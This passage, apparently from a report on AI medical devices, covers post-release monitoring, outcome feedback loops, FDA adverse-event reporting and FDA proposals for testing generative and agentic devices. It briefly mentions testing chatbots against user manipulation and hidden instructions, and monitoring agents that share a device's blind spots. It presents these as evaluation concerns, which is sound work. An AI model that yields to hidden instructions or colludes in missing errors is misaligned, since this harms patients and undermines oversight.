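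Monitoring subgroups takes even longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group, which means 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their two London services found 73 such cancers among all the women in the silent study. The researchers suggest pooling results over longer, overlapping periods, which gives steadier estimates but takes longer to reveal a sudden change.

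Pooling cases from several hospitals shortens the wait. Fifty hospitals with five cases a week each would collect 252 in about a week. But if sensitivity fell to 85% at one of them, the pooled figure would drop by only a tenth of a percentage point. Because the Grampian machines were upgraded at different times, even figures for a single hospital would have made that jump harder to see. The monitoring team therefore needs separate results for each site and machine, even though small changes will take longer to detect that way.

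### When a warning changes the outcome

All these methods assume that the device does not affect the outcome used to score it. This is reasonable for a mammogram reader, because flagging a tumour does not change the biopsy result, but it is wrong for a device that warns of something doctors can prevent, because they may act on the warning and prevent it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 hospital patients will deteriorate without treatment. An alarm correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 90 correctly flagged patients. The hospital then records 55 deteriorations, of which the alarm flagged 45, so its sensitivity appears to be 82% instead of 90%. The 45 patients who didn't deteriorate because they were treated count as false alarms, so its specificity appears to be 86% instead of 90%. If the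 treatment always worked, the only recorded deteriorations would be the ten that the alarm missed, and its measured sensitivity would be zero.

A control chart would prompt this hospital to investigate a device that was saving patients. Retraining on the same records could do more harm. The new model would give lower scores to patients who look like the 45, because such patients usually do well in those records. Without the warning, staff might not treat them in time.

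A device that sets doses itself is harder still to monitor, because it leaves no untreated patients to compare with. The maker of an insulin controller can count how often its users' glucose drops too low. But an increase could come from a fault in the controller or from a change in who uses it.

### Simulated feedback loops

A false warning can also cause the outcome it predicts. Adam, Chang and colleagues considered a model that predicts death in intensive care (*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, 2020). If it wrongly predicts that a patient will die and the doctors believe it, they may offer comfort care instead of treatment. The patient then dies, so the prediction looks correct in the records used to train the next version.

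They simulated this with 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, in which about 10% of patients died. When the model wrongly predicted death, the simulation changed the patient's recorded outcome to death with a probability that represented how much doctors trusted the model. The researchers updated the model on the altered records, reset its cut-off to target a 20% false positive rate, and tested it on unaltered records.

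When the doctors fully trusted the model, false positives kept increasing with each update. In one experiment with 50 updates, the AUC hardly changed, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the right order while its cut-off moved. With the feedback loop present, a model trained on the first two years of data and never updated did better than one updated every year, though yearly updates were clearly better without the loop. Updating on recent data alone, which an earlier study had recommended for adapting to a new records system, was among the worst policies. Including the original training data in the updates slowed the damage.

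The model also got worse more slowly when doctors relied on it less. Adam and colleagues tested making doctors' trust depend on the model's error rate on its original training data. This helped with one type of model but not with another, whose rising cut-off made it appear to improve on the original data while it got worse on new patients.

The simulation was deliberately a worst case. In a real hospital, not every patient wrongly predicted to die would die because their doctor believed the prediction. The simulation shows that the loop can ruin a model, but not how often it does.

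Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated the opposite effect, in which warnings lead to treatment that helps. They used data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, and varied how often doctors acted on a warning and how well the treatment worked. With sensitivity held at 90%, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.

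Using one model could also make another less accurate. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when trained on records made while a kidney-injury model was in use. When hospitals introduced both models at once, each lowered the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A device's performance could therefore fall because a hospital had bought another company's product, and the device's maker would not find the cause in its own logs.

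Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting. They acknowledge that hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will follow a model or how much the treatment will help. They studied only yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### Methods for breaking the loop

Hospitals need to know which patients a prediction affected. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking how and when predictions influence decisions, because most proposed remedies depend on that information. Recording whether a doctor gave a drug because of a warning is much harder than logging when the warning appeared. Vaid and colleagues also advise developers to simulate their updating strategy at each hospital before using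 it there.

Adam and colleagues suggest watching whether the share of recorded deaths that the model predicted rises after release. This apparent improvement can be a sign that the model's wrong predictions are coming true. The researchers also tried removing doubtful cases before each update. Discarding every patient whom the model had predicted would die worked best, and did almost as well as removing only the falsified records. But the model then stops learning about the sickest patients, who matter most.

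Another approach is to monitor only untreated patients, since treatment has not changed their outcomes. But the device will have rated most of them as low risk, so their outcomes are weak evidence of how accurate its high-risk warnings are. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) addresses this confounding by medical interventions, drawing on earlier work on CUSUM charts. Comparing predicted with actual outcomes among similar untreated patients can help, provided the records contain the doctors' reasons for treating some patients and not others.

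Developers can also change what the model predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends "prediction under intervention", in which the model estimates a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. A recovery after treatment then counts as evidence about treated patients, so the model no longer learns from it that the original danger was small. Ideally, such models are trained on data from randomised trials. Those trained on ordinary records have the same weakness as the AI Clinician, because they must adjust for everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

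A hospital could get cleaner evidence by hiding the device's warnings for a small random share of patients and comparing their outcomes with other patients'. Doctors would reasonably refuse if they believed the alarm saved lives. Hiding warnings is easier to justify when a new device's benefit is still in doubt, or when a hospital is introducing the device ward by ward and some patients would have to wait for it anyway.

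### What adverse-event reports capture

The main US system for finding problems after release was not built to detect drift. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause them if they happened again. The reports go into the FDA's MAUDE database.

Babic and colleagues looked there for reports on 823 AI devices and found 943, made from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a glucose meter, accounted for 63% of the reports. They write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but the four most-reported product types in their table make up only 82%. Either way, most AI devices had few reports or none. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* likewise found 489 adverse events involving only 36 devices, 5.2% of those it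 examined.

A device with few reports may still fail often. A conscientious company may report more than a careless one, and the database does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. In the sample that Babic and colleagues studied, no report gave the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether a health professional had made the report, compared with 43% for devices in general. According to both reports classed as deaths, the device was not to blame.

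A more basic problem is that many failures of AI devices do not count as events. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single prediction proves it, because a patient with an 80% chance may still be healthy. Finding the fault requires comparing all 100 predictions with the diagnoses, but the reporting system collects reports on one patient at a time. Doctors may also ignore a device they find useless, without telling anyone.

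Recalls provide a rough test of how much the reports miss. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries for the devices in their recall study. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no entry in either source, though the search may have missed some entries listed under other names. Even so, a regulator that relied on these two sources would have had no warning about roughly half of the devices later recalled.

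Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes in training data or conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results. This would capture changes a manufacturer knows about, but would have missed the Grampian upgrade unless someone at the hospital had noticed it and told the manufacturer.

### Who should monitor, and who should pay

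The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025) noted that makers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions. The FDA proposed no rules but asked what people measure after release, where they get the data, what triggers a closer look, how users affect performance, and what makes monitoring difficult. It was particularly interested in methods already working at scale.

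The agency received more than 100 comments. According to MedTech Dive, patients wanted stronger and more open monitoring. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that people experience a device's errors as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about their care, and that ordinary performance measures rarely record these effects. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, asked that patients be told when AI is involved in their care and when a model changes.

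Hospitals and surgeons supported monitoring but wanted manufacturers to do it. The American Hospital Association argued that hospitals cannot easily find flaws in opaque models, and that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff. It asked the FDA to require monitoring based on a device's risk, ranging from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance. It also wanted adverse-event reports to cover risks specific to AI, because the current categories are only malfunction, injury and death, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

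Manufacturers' groups opposed new requirements for all AI devices. AdvaMed, one of the largest, said existing quality rules provide for surveillance after release. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association pointed to the rules on feedback, complaints and faulty products. It also suggested that locked models may carry less risk and may not need monitoring, while models that update themselves could need special measures.

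The recall rates of unchanged systems in Grampian and London went far off target, which makes the argument about locked models hard to accept. A locked model needs fewer checks than an adaptive one because it cannot learn new mistakes, but its maker still needs to know when a hospital's equipment or patients no longer match those in the original test.

AdvaMed's argument is stronger for obvious faults. If a device suddenly flagged three times as many women for recall, radiologists would complain, and the existing rules would require the manufacturer to investigate. Complaints are a poor way to find a gradual loss of sensitivity, because neither the patient nor the doctor knows at the time that the device has missed something. Matching regulation to risk, which nearly all the groups favoured, is sensible, but it does not remove the need to collect outcomes for devices that could do serious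 harm.

Neither the hospital nor the manufacturer can monitor performance well alone, because the hospital has the diagnoses and knows when it changes a scanner, while the manufacturer understands the model and can compare many hospitals. A small hospital with one confirmed case a week would need almost five years to detect the fall from 90% to 85% alone. The manufacturer should therefore probably pay for the monitoring and do most of the analysis, while hospitals supply outcomes and report changes in equipment. Hospitals would still pay part of the cost through higher prices, but a small hospital would not have to employ its own statisticians.

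Manufacturers also have a financial reason not to look too hard for faults in their own products, so someone independent should be able to check the results. Kelly and colleagues call for independent platforms that monitor performance as it happens. ECRI may help build something similar in the United States. According to Health Data Management, ECRI said in November 2026 that it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform, and was looking for hospitals to help develop a way of evaluating them after release.

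The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 says that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*), but the draft is not binding. The FDA (2026) has since asked for views on monitoring generative devices too. Monitoring these devices will matter more if the FDA accepts greater uncertainty about them before release.

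## Testing devices built on generative models

Most of the devices discussed so far give a label, a score or a dose, so testers can list the possible answers in advance. A device built on a generative model composes its answer, usually as text. It accepts almost any input and may do several jobs in one conversation, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations it will have to handle.

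### What makes them hard to test

A symptom checker that asked 20 yes-or-no questions would have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. If patients describe their symptoms in their own words, the number of possible descriptions has no useful limit. The developers also know less about what the model has learned. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for an advisory committee, explains that developers often train generative models on datasets so large that nobody can know everything in them. The models can also hallucinate, meaning they produce false content to satisfy a request, and users may not be able to tell that it is false.

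The breadth of what these models can do makes a device's intended use harder to define. A model trained to recognise tumour tissue in one kind of biopsy might work on several others. If a device sold for explaining blood results will also suggest a diagnosis when a patient asks, the FDA cannot easily decide how risky the device is or what evidence it needs.

Answers vary from one run to the next as well. If a device gives unsafe advice about a particular patient in one run out of 20, a tester who tries the case once will probably see a safe answer. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the tester must run the same case 59 times. Repeating every case can also distinguish a device that always fails on 5% of cases, perhaps those about pregnant patients, from one that fails 5% of the time on every case. A single pass through the test set would show about the same error rate for both. The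 maker can block questions about pregnancy to prevent the first device's failures, but the second device's failures aren't confined to a topic that could be blocked.

Over a long conversation, the device's role can change from providing information to directing treatment. A patient who asks about a high potassium result may get a definition, then an explanation that some blood pressure drugs raise potassium, and finally advice to stop taking one. Each reply follows naturally from the last. A test made up of single questions would miss this change.

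Many device makers will build on another company's foundation model. The supplier generally doesn't intend its model to be a medical device and may change it for reasons unrelated to medicine.

### Errors over many steps

Some generative products are agents, which plan a series of steps and use tools such as a records search or a prescribing system. To renew a prescription, an agent might have to find the right patient, read the latest kidney test, check for interactions and calculate a dose. If a task has 20 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and failures are independent, every step succeeds in about 82% of runs (0.99²⁰), so nearly one run in five contains an error.

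| Reliability of each step | All of 5 steps succeed | All of 20 steps succeed | All of 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Real failures are rarely independent. If every error came from the same 1% of patients, such as those with duplicate records, 99% of runs would succeed. But one mistake can also make the results of later steps wrong. An agent that reads a weight of 150 pounds as 150 kilograms may then apply the dosing formula correctly and still give more than twice the right dose. Testing the calculation step alone would not reveal this, so testers need to run whole tasks.

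If a check between steps catches and corrects nine in ten errors, the share of 20-step runs with no remaining error rises from 82% to 98%. Some of these checks can be ordinary code, such as the rule that stops an insulin pump from raising the dose when glucose is low.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices, with 26 questions for the public. The agency's web page describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper changes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA could use the approaches it discusses under its existing legal powers or would need new ones.

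Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) examines the proposals in detail. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get generative AI devices cleared, and it has campaigned for some of the proposals since 2024. It considers one already cleared product, from the company UpDoc, to have a narrow language-model function, although the US health department says that the FDA has authorised no generative device.

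The FDA's discussion paper applies only to software that meets the legal definition of a device. For many developers, the most important question is which generative functions meet that definition, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not explain this.

### Two scales of risk

The FDA would rate each function on two scales. One measures how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing the user, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output.

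Innolitics ranks advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash as low risk. It ranks advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, as high risk, even though the software only advises. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because a mistake with the stroke drug is much more dangerous.

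Lenz compares the two scales to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, because an error is more likely to reach the patient when fewer people check it. However, the automation bias described earlier makes it uncertain how much a supervisor reduces that probability.

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an answer can be more directive if it is more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The FDA also asks whether software is riskier when its users are patients, or generalists doing a specialist's work, because they may be less able to spot a mistake.

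A chatbot also fails if it sends too many people to hospital. If ten of 1,000 people with chest discomfort need emergency care, a chatbot that sends everyone will catch all ten, but it will also send 990 people who don't need to go, and some of them may ignore its next warning.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and suppliers of foundation models, supports the two scales but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because without them manufacturers may rate similar products differently. It also warns that if requirements rise sharply at a boundary on the grid, companies will base their designs on the boundary instead of the risk. Covington notes that the FDA has not specified how much evidence it would want for each part of the grid or how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

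The Chamber also opposes treating software for patients as riskier by default. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. The example is fair, but the first scale already separates those two products. Software for patients calls for caution because patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong, and that applies to both products.

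### Ten abilities to benchmark

Before release, the maker would run benchmarks, which are repeatable tests that don't involve patient care. The FDA wants makers to test the finished device, not just the foundation model. This makes sense because the device's instructions, safety filters and information sources can change what the same model produces. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a maker would choose among them according to the device's intended use and risk.

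| Ability | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Time taken to escalate, false reassurance, needless alarm |
| Staying within scope | Manipulation by users, hidden instructions, gradual drift, refusal of proper requests |
| Admitting uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
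| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, range of diagnoses considered, settling on one too soon |
| Handling numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Communicating | Patients' understanding, empathy, coercive language, over-reliance |
| Reliability | Repeated runs, rewording, order of information, long conversations |
| Performance in subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
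| Agentic conduct | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, human checks before irreversible actions |

Improving a device on one of these measures can make it worse on another. For example, a chatbot that refuses more often is less likely to stray from its purpose, but it will also refuse more legitimate questions. Testing for both problems together shows when a maker has improved one score by worsening the other.

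Agents need a different kind of test because their final message may not show a mistake they made earlier. If an agent asks for a patient's latest kidney result and the records system returns one from three years ago, the agent should stop or ask a person. If it carries on, the prescription it writes may look normal. Testers therefore have to make the tools return such errors and examine the record of what the agent did.

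The maker would set its methods, scoring rules and pass marks before testing. The scorers would have to be independent of both the maker and the company that supplied the foundation model, and the FDA would expect the same of a language model used as a scorer. Innolitics takes this to mean that using language models as scorers is acceptable. It suggests, for example, that experts could grade 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, and that a model trained on their grades could grade the rest.

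An automated judge would save a lot of money, but its mistakes would distort the result. If it misses half of all unsafe reports, a device that produces them 4% of the time will appear to do so only 2% of the time. Comparing the judge's grades with the experts' gives a rough estimate of how often it misses them. The 1,000 reports graded by the experts would include about 40 unsafe ones, so if the judge missed 20 of those, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

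### Confirming the results with patients or actors

A benchmark can't fully predict how a device will perform in a clinic, so the FDA is considering a second stage called clinical confirmation. It could take five forms, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

- Retrospective evaluation: the maker runs the device on real patients' past inputs, adding artificial cases where data are scarce.
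- Silent testing, as described earlier.
- Standardised patients: trained actors consult the device.
- Clinician adjudication: experts judge how the device handled real cases.
- A prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study.

Testing on past inputs and silent testing work well for software that drafts a report from a scan, because the scan stays the same whatever the software writes. They are less useful for a device that interviews patients. If the device would have asked about recent travel and the doctor didn't, the record contains no answer, and every later question might have been different. Silent tests of an insulin controller have the same weakness.

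Actors playing patients can answer whatever the device asks, which makes them the best early test of its conversation. But someone who knows the diagnosis writes their scripts, so they may describe symptoms more clearly than real patients, who often leave out the important symptom or mention it last. Actors are also expensive, which limits the number of cases they can test. If they presented 200 emergencies and the device recognised every one, it could still miss up to 1.5% of emergencies.

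The maker also needs a benchmark for questions that have no single correct answer. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports two that the FDA mentions: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of "a median clinician in practice". The choice can decide whether a device passes. If a typical clinician agrees with the panel in 85% of cases and the device agrees in 88%, the device beats the clinician but still disagrees with the panel in 12 cases out of 100. A regulator should know whether those 12 include emergencies before accepting that result.

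Lenz finds the five forms reasonable and notes that other kinds of device have used them. She expects sample sizes and statistical analysis to be the difficult part, and the FDA has asked for advice on both.

### Assessing devices like clinicians

The FDA calls this combination of benchmarks and clinical confirmation a competency-based approach. It bases the idea on how doctors train, obtain licences, practise under supervision and are periodically reassessed. According to Innolitics, the FDA cites three publications on the subject: a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), an article by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), and one by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025).

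The FDA compares testing open-ended devices to assessing doctors, who aren't tested on every patient they might meet. Examiners sample from a wide range of knowledge and skills, supervisors watch new doctors at work, and others reassess them later. The FDA argues that it could accept a similar mixture of evidence for a device, since nobody can test every possible input either. This is a sensible way to handle endless inputs, and it also draws attention to behaviour that an accuracy figure would miss, such as whether a chatbot asks a necessary question before giving advice.

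A foundation model's score on a public benchmark can be misleading, because the enormous collection of text it learned from may include the benchmark. If the model had memorised the answers to 30% of the questions and could answer 80% of the others, it would score 86%. The FDA recognises this problem, called contamination. It also warns that public benchmarks can become saturated, meaning that most models score too high for the test to distinguish between them, and may not reflect the patients a device will be used on.

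Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test data and carry out part of the assessment. A hidden test set shared by all makers would reduce contamination and let reviewers compare products. As with any reused test set, the organisation running it would still need to limit how often each maker could take the test and how much detail it received about the results.

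A deeper objection to testing language models with medical exams is that an exam samples only part of what a doctor needs to know, and examiners rely on what they know about people to judge the rest. A doctor who can work out a child's dose from the child's weight will do so whether the nurse mentions the weight first or last, but a language model may give a different answer when somebody rewords the question or reorders the facts. The FDA's reliability tests check for this, but only in the variations that testers think of. Doctors also have years of supervised practice before their exams, so even for them a good score is only part of the evidence.

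A doctor who misunderstands a drug interaction puts their own patients at risk, but a widely used device with the same fault puts patients at risk at every hospital that uses it, all at the same time. A pass mark that is acceptable for one new doctor may therefore be too low for a device.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests that software has general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks under the conditions of the intended use, with a clear account of where the device is unreliable. This may differ little in practice from the FDA's approach, which also ties tests to intended use. But the Chamber's wording is safer, because a maker would have less excuse to claim that good results on one task apply to another.

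Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Her more serious complaint is that the FDA has not explained how to write the design inputs that should supply the pass marks. Makers can probably write them for known dangers. For example, a maker could require that in at least 99% of runs where a simulated patient describes crushing chest pain, the device tells the patient within two replies to call an ambulance. Writing requirements for dangers nobody has thought of is much harder, and the competency approach doesn't solve that problem.

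Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts have questioned the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work and foresee confusion between regulators. US states license doctors, and Utah's medical board has already objected to an AI that renews prescriptions.

### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after

The FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device in return for stronger monitoring after release. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release covers one version of the device in one group of patients, and that the cost of the study can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. It also argues that monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted, and that a serious manufacturer would do it anyway. Its founder once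 suggested shifting the balance of evidence to "90/10 premarket-to-postmarket", which could mean 90% before release and 10% after, or the reverse.

 

The FDA already makes this kind of trade on a small scale. Its TEMPO pilot, which includes Limbic's therapy calls, lets companies collect data from ordinary use without premarket authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance also allowed data collected after release to settle some remaining doubts about a device's effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to do this.

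Whether the trade protects patients depends on how quickly monitoring finds a fault. A triage chatbot might handle a million conversations a month, of which 10,000 involve an emergency. If it passed the test with 200 actors, it could still be missing 1.5% of emergencies, or 150 a month. Clinicians who review 500 random conversations a month would find one missed emergency every 13 months on average, by which time the chatbot would have missed about 2,000.

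Choosing the conversations better would speed this up. If software picked out 50,000 conversations a month that mentioned a warning sign, and those included all the missed emergencies, the same reviewers would find one about every three weeks. But the filter would miss some patients who describe their symptoms in unusual ways, and the chatbot may well fail on the same people.

Limiting the release also reduces the harm. With 10,000 conversations a month instead of a million, reviewing 500 a month would still take 13 months on average to find one missed emergency, but the chatbot would have missed about 20 by then instead of 2,000. The trade is therefore most reasonable for a device that has a limited release at first and whose mistakes are mild, quick to show and easy to reverse. These conditions fit a device that gives advice about poison ivy but not one that starts stroke treatment.

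The FDA is considering three kinds of monitoring: repeating the original benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift. Repeating a benchmark can reveal changes in the device but not in the patients. In Grampian, rerunning Mia on old mammograms would have given the same results as before, because the fault came from new images. Hall Render reports that the FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of the monitoring, and recognises that those agents would need evaluating too. An agent built on the same foundation model as the device might overlook the same mistakes.

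### When the supplier changes the model

A device maker can control its own releases, but the foundation model's supplier may change the model at any time. Under the definitions used earlier, a device is adaptive if the supplier alters the model's parameters without a new release by the maker, even if the device never learns from patients. The maker may also change the device without changing the model, by rewriting its instructions or safety filters, or by changing how it looks up information.

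The simplest protection is a contract that fixes the model version and requires the supplier to give notice of any change. This gives the maker time to test a replacement, though the maker can't keep using the old version once the supplier stops offering it. Makers can also run their own tests to detect unannounced changes, and Innolitics has proposed repeating them every night.

Nightly tests detect large changes in accuracy sooner than small ones. Suppose a device normally gets 95% of cases right, and every night the maker draws 500 cases from a large test bank and raises an alarm if the device gets fewer than 460 right. If the model did not change, a false alarm would occur about once every two years. If the supplier's update lowered accuracy to 92%, the alarm would usually sound within a few days. A fall to 94% would take about five weeks to detect on average. A dangerous new error that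 affected one case in 1,000 would go unnoticed among the 25 or so ordinary errors each night, unless the maker examined serious errors separately.

The FDA has not decided what a maker should do after finding a change. Arnold & Porter reports a range of options, from recording it in the company's quality system to getting FDA authorisation before using the new model. A change control plan could cover some updates, but the maker often can't describe a supplier's next model in advance. The plan could instead describe the tests that any new model must pass, though it would then be looser than the FDA now recommends.

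The FDA suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" to give reviewers more information about these models. A supplier would send the agency confidential details of its model, and device makers could refer to those details with the supplier's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a system for drugs that lets a gel capsule maker tell the FDA what is in its capsules without telling the drug manufacturer.

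Hall Render lists what a file might contain, including the model's design, the sources of its training data, known failures, results for subgroups, and promises about updates. The file would not authorise the model for medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective. It would avoid duplicated work when many devices use the same model. But suppliers may not take part because they have "limited incentive to disclose" such information, a problem the FDA raises in its questions. A supplier that earns little from medicine may see only cost and legal risk. Device makers could give suppliers a reason to file by preferring those that do.

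The FDA has proposed no separate framework for AI agents. It asks whether long chains of actions, outside tools and fewer chances for human review call for extra evaluation. It would probably regulate an agent that controls another medical device, but many agents that schedule appointments or write up notes will fall outside its remit.

### Responses to the paper

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

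Organisations of doctors and hospitals want the makers to be responsible for safety and performance. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. This is persuasive for faults in the model, which a clinician can't inspect, but less so for faults that arise from how a hospital sets up and uses the device, because the hospital may be the only one able to see them. The AMA, the largest association of US doctors, has called for oversight based on risk.

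Besides criticizing the grid and "competency", the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to develop its evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. It also wants examples of when silent testing would provide enough evidence. It does not want a product's position on the grid to determine its legal class or route to market.

Some of the disagreement predates the discussion paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient for generative products, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. The discussion paper leaves this legal question open.

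People outside the industry have focused on what happens after release and on products the FDA doesn't review. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring because current standards are too loose. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but in her experience they don't always. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions even when their makers don't market them for health. That would greatly extend the FDA's role, since its authority depends on a product's intended use.

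The FDA has not yet turned the comments into rules. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in early November that the agency plans to develop policy on these devices. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA took more than five years to move from its 2019 discussion paper on devices that change to its final guidance on change plans in December 2024.

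## How approval rules shape the devices that reach patients

The FDA may take years to write rules for generative devices, so companies that want to sell products now must follow the existing rules. Some build devices that current tests can cover, and others build software that needs no review. Insulin products are good examples of designs that pass, because people who take insulin need frequent dose changes and a wrong dose can kill them.

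### A pump that adapts to its user

Beta Bionics' iLet is an automated insulin system for people with type 1 diabetes, who make little or no insulin. They need a steady background supply and extra doses at meals and when their glucose is high. Most automated pumps require details of the patient's usual doses at setup, and users must count the carbohydrate in each meal. The iLet requires only their body weight at setup. Users announce a meal by choosing whether it contains less carbohydrate than usual, the usual amount or more, and they cannot change the dose.

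The FDA's clearance documents (2023) describe three algorithms that run side by side. One learns how much background insulin the user needs, another gives correction doses, and the third sets meal doses. Every five minutes, the software receives a reading from a glucose sensor and commands the pump. If glucose keeps rising too high after a user's usual breakfast, for example, the software can learn to give more insulin for that meal.

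Other parts of the system cannot adapt. Users can choose a glucose target of 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL, but the software cannot set its own. It can give at most 11.5 units of background insulin an hour, 24 units for a meal and 3 units as an automatic correction in response to a sensor reading. Its learning method also stays the same until the maker releases a new version.

The iLet is adaptive if its estimates of a user's insulin needs count as model parameters, because they change during use without a new release. The FDA apparently doesn't count them, since one of its officials said 18 months after this clearance that the agency had authorised no adaptive AI device. The distinction is reasonable. A thermostat that learns how fast a house warms up still runs the same program, which engineers can test on many kinds of house. A further clearance in April 2026 includes a change control plan, according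 to Innolitics' *iLet ACE Pump* (2026), but the plan covers the pump and not the dosing software.

### The special controls for insulin controllers

The FDA created this device type in December 2019, when it granted a De Novo request for Control-IQ, the system that later became the iLet's predicate. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the special controls. Among other things, a maker must:

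- provide clinical data that represent the intended users, and cover each type of insulin or justify leaving one out
- show in a study that users can operate the device safely
- show that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump
- accept readings only from sensors, and command only pumps, that the FDA has cleared for this purpose, unless the agency agrees to an alternative
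- trace every hazard to a control that it has tested in the final design
- keep a record of commands, malfunctions and alarms

The label must also warn against use in children unless evidence shows that the device is safe for them. If the FDA thinks it necessary, the maker has to collect data on rare harms after release.

The rule sets no minimum performance. It repeatedly requires evidence that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", which leaves much to the reviewers' judgment. It also has no separate requirement for adaptation, which the maker tests as part of the whole system.

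### The iLet trial

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) reports the main results of the trial behind the clearance. Investigators at 16 US centres randomly assigned 326 people aged 6 to 79, 219 to the iLet and 107 to their usual insulin treatment with a continuous glucose sensor. About 30% of the comparison group already used a partly automated pump, so it was harder for the iLet to show a benefit than it would have been against manual treatment alone.

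The main measure was glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two or three months. Over 13 weeks it fell from 7.9% to 7.3% in the iLet group and stayed at 7.7% in the comparison group. The adjusted difference was 0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6). The iLet also gave users an extra 2.6 hours a day in the target glucose range.

A lower average would be no benefit if the pump achieved it by giving too much insulin. The investigators therefore set a non-inferiority margin of one percentage point for time spent below 54 mg/dL, a dangerously low level. This margin was generous, because participants started at about 0.2% and even five times that would have fallen within it. The estimated difference was zero, and the confidence interval ruled out an increase of more than 0.04 points.

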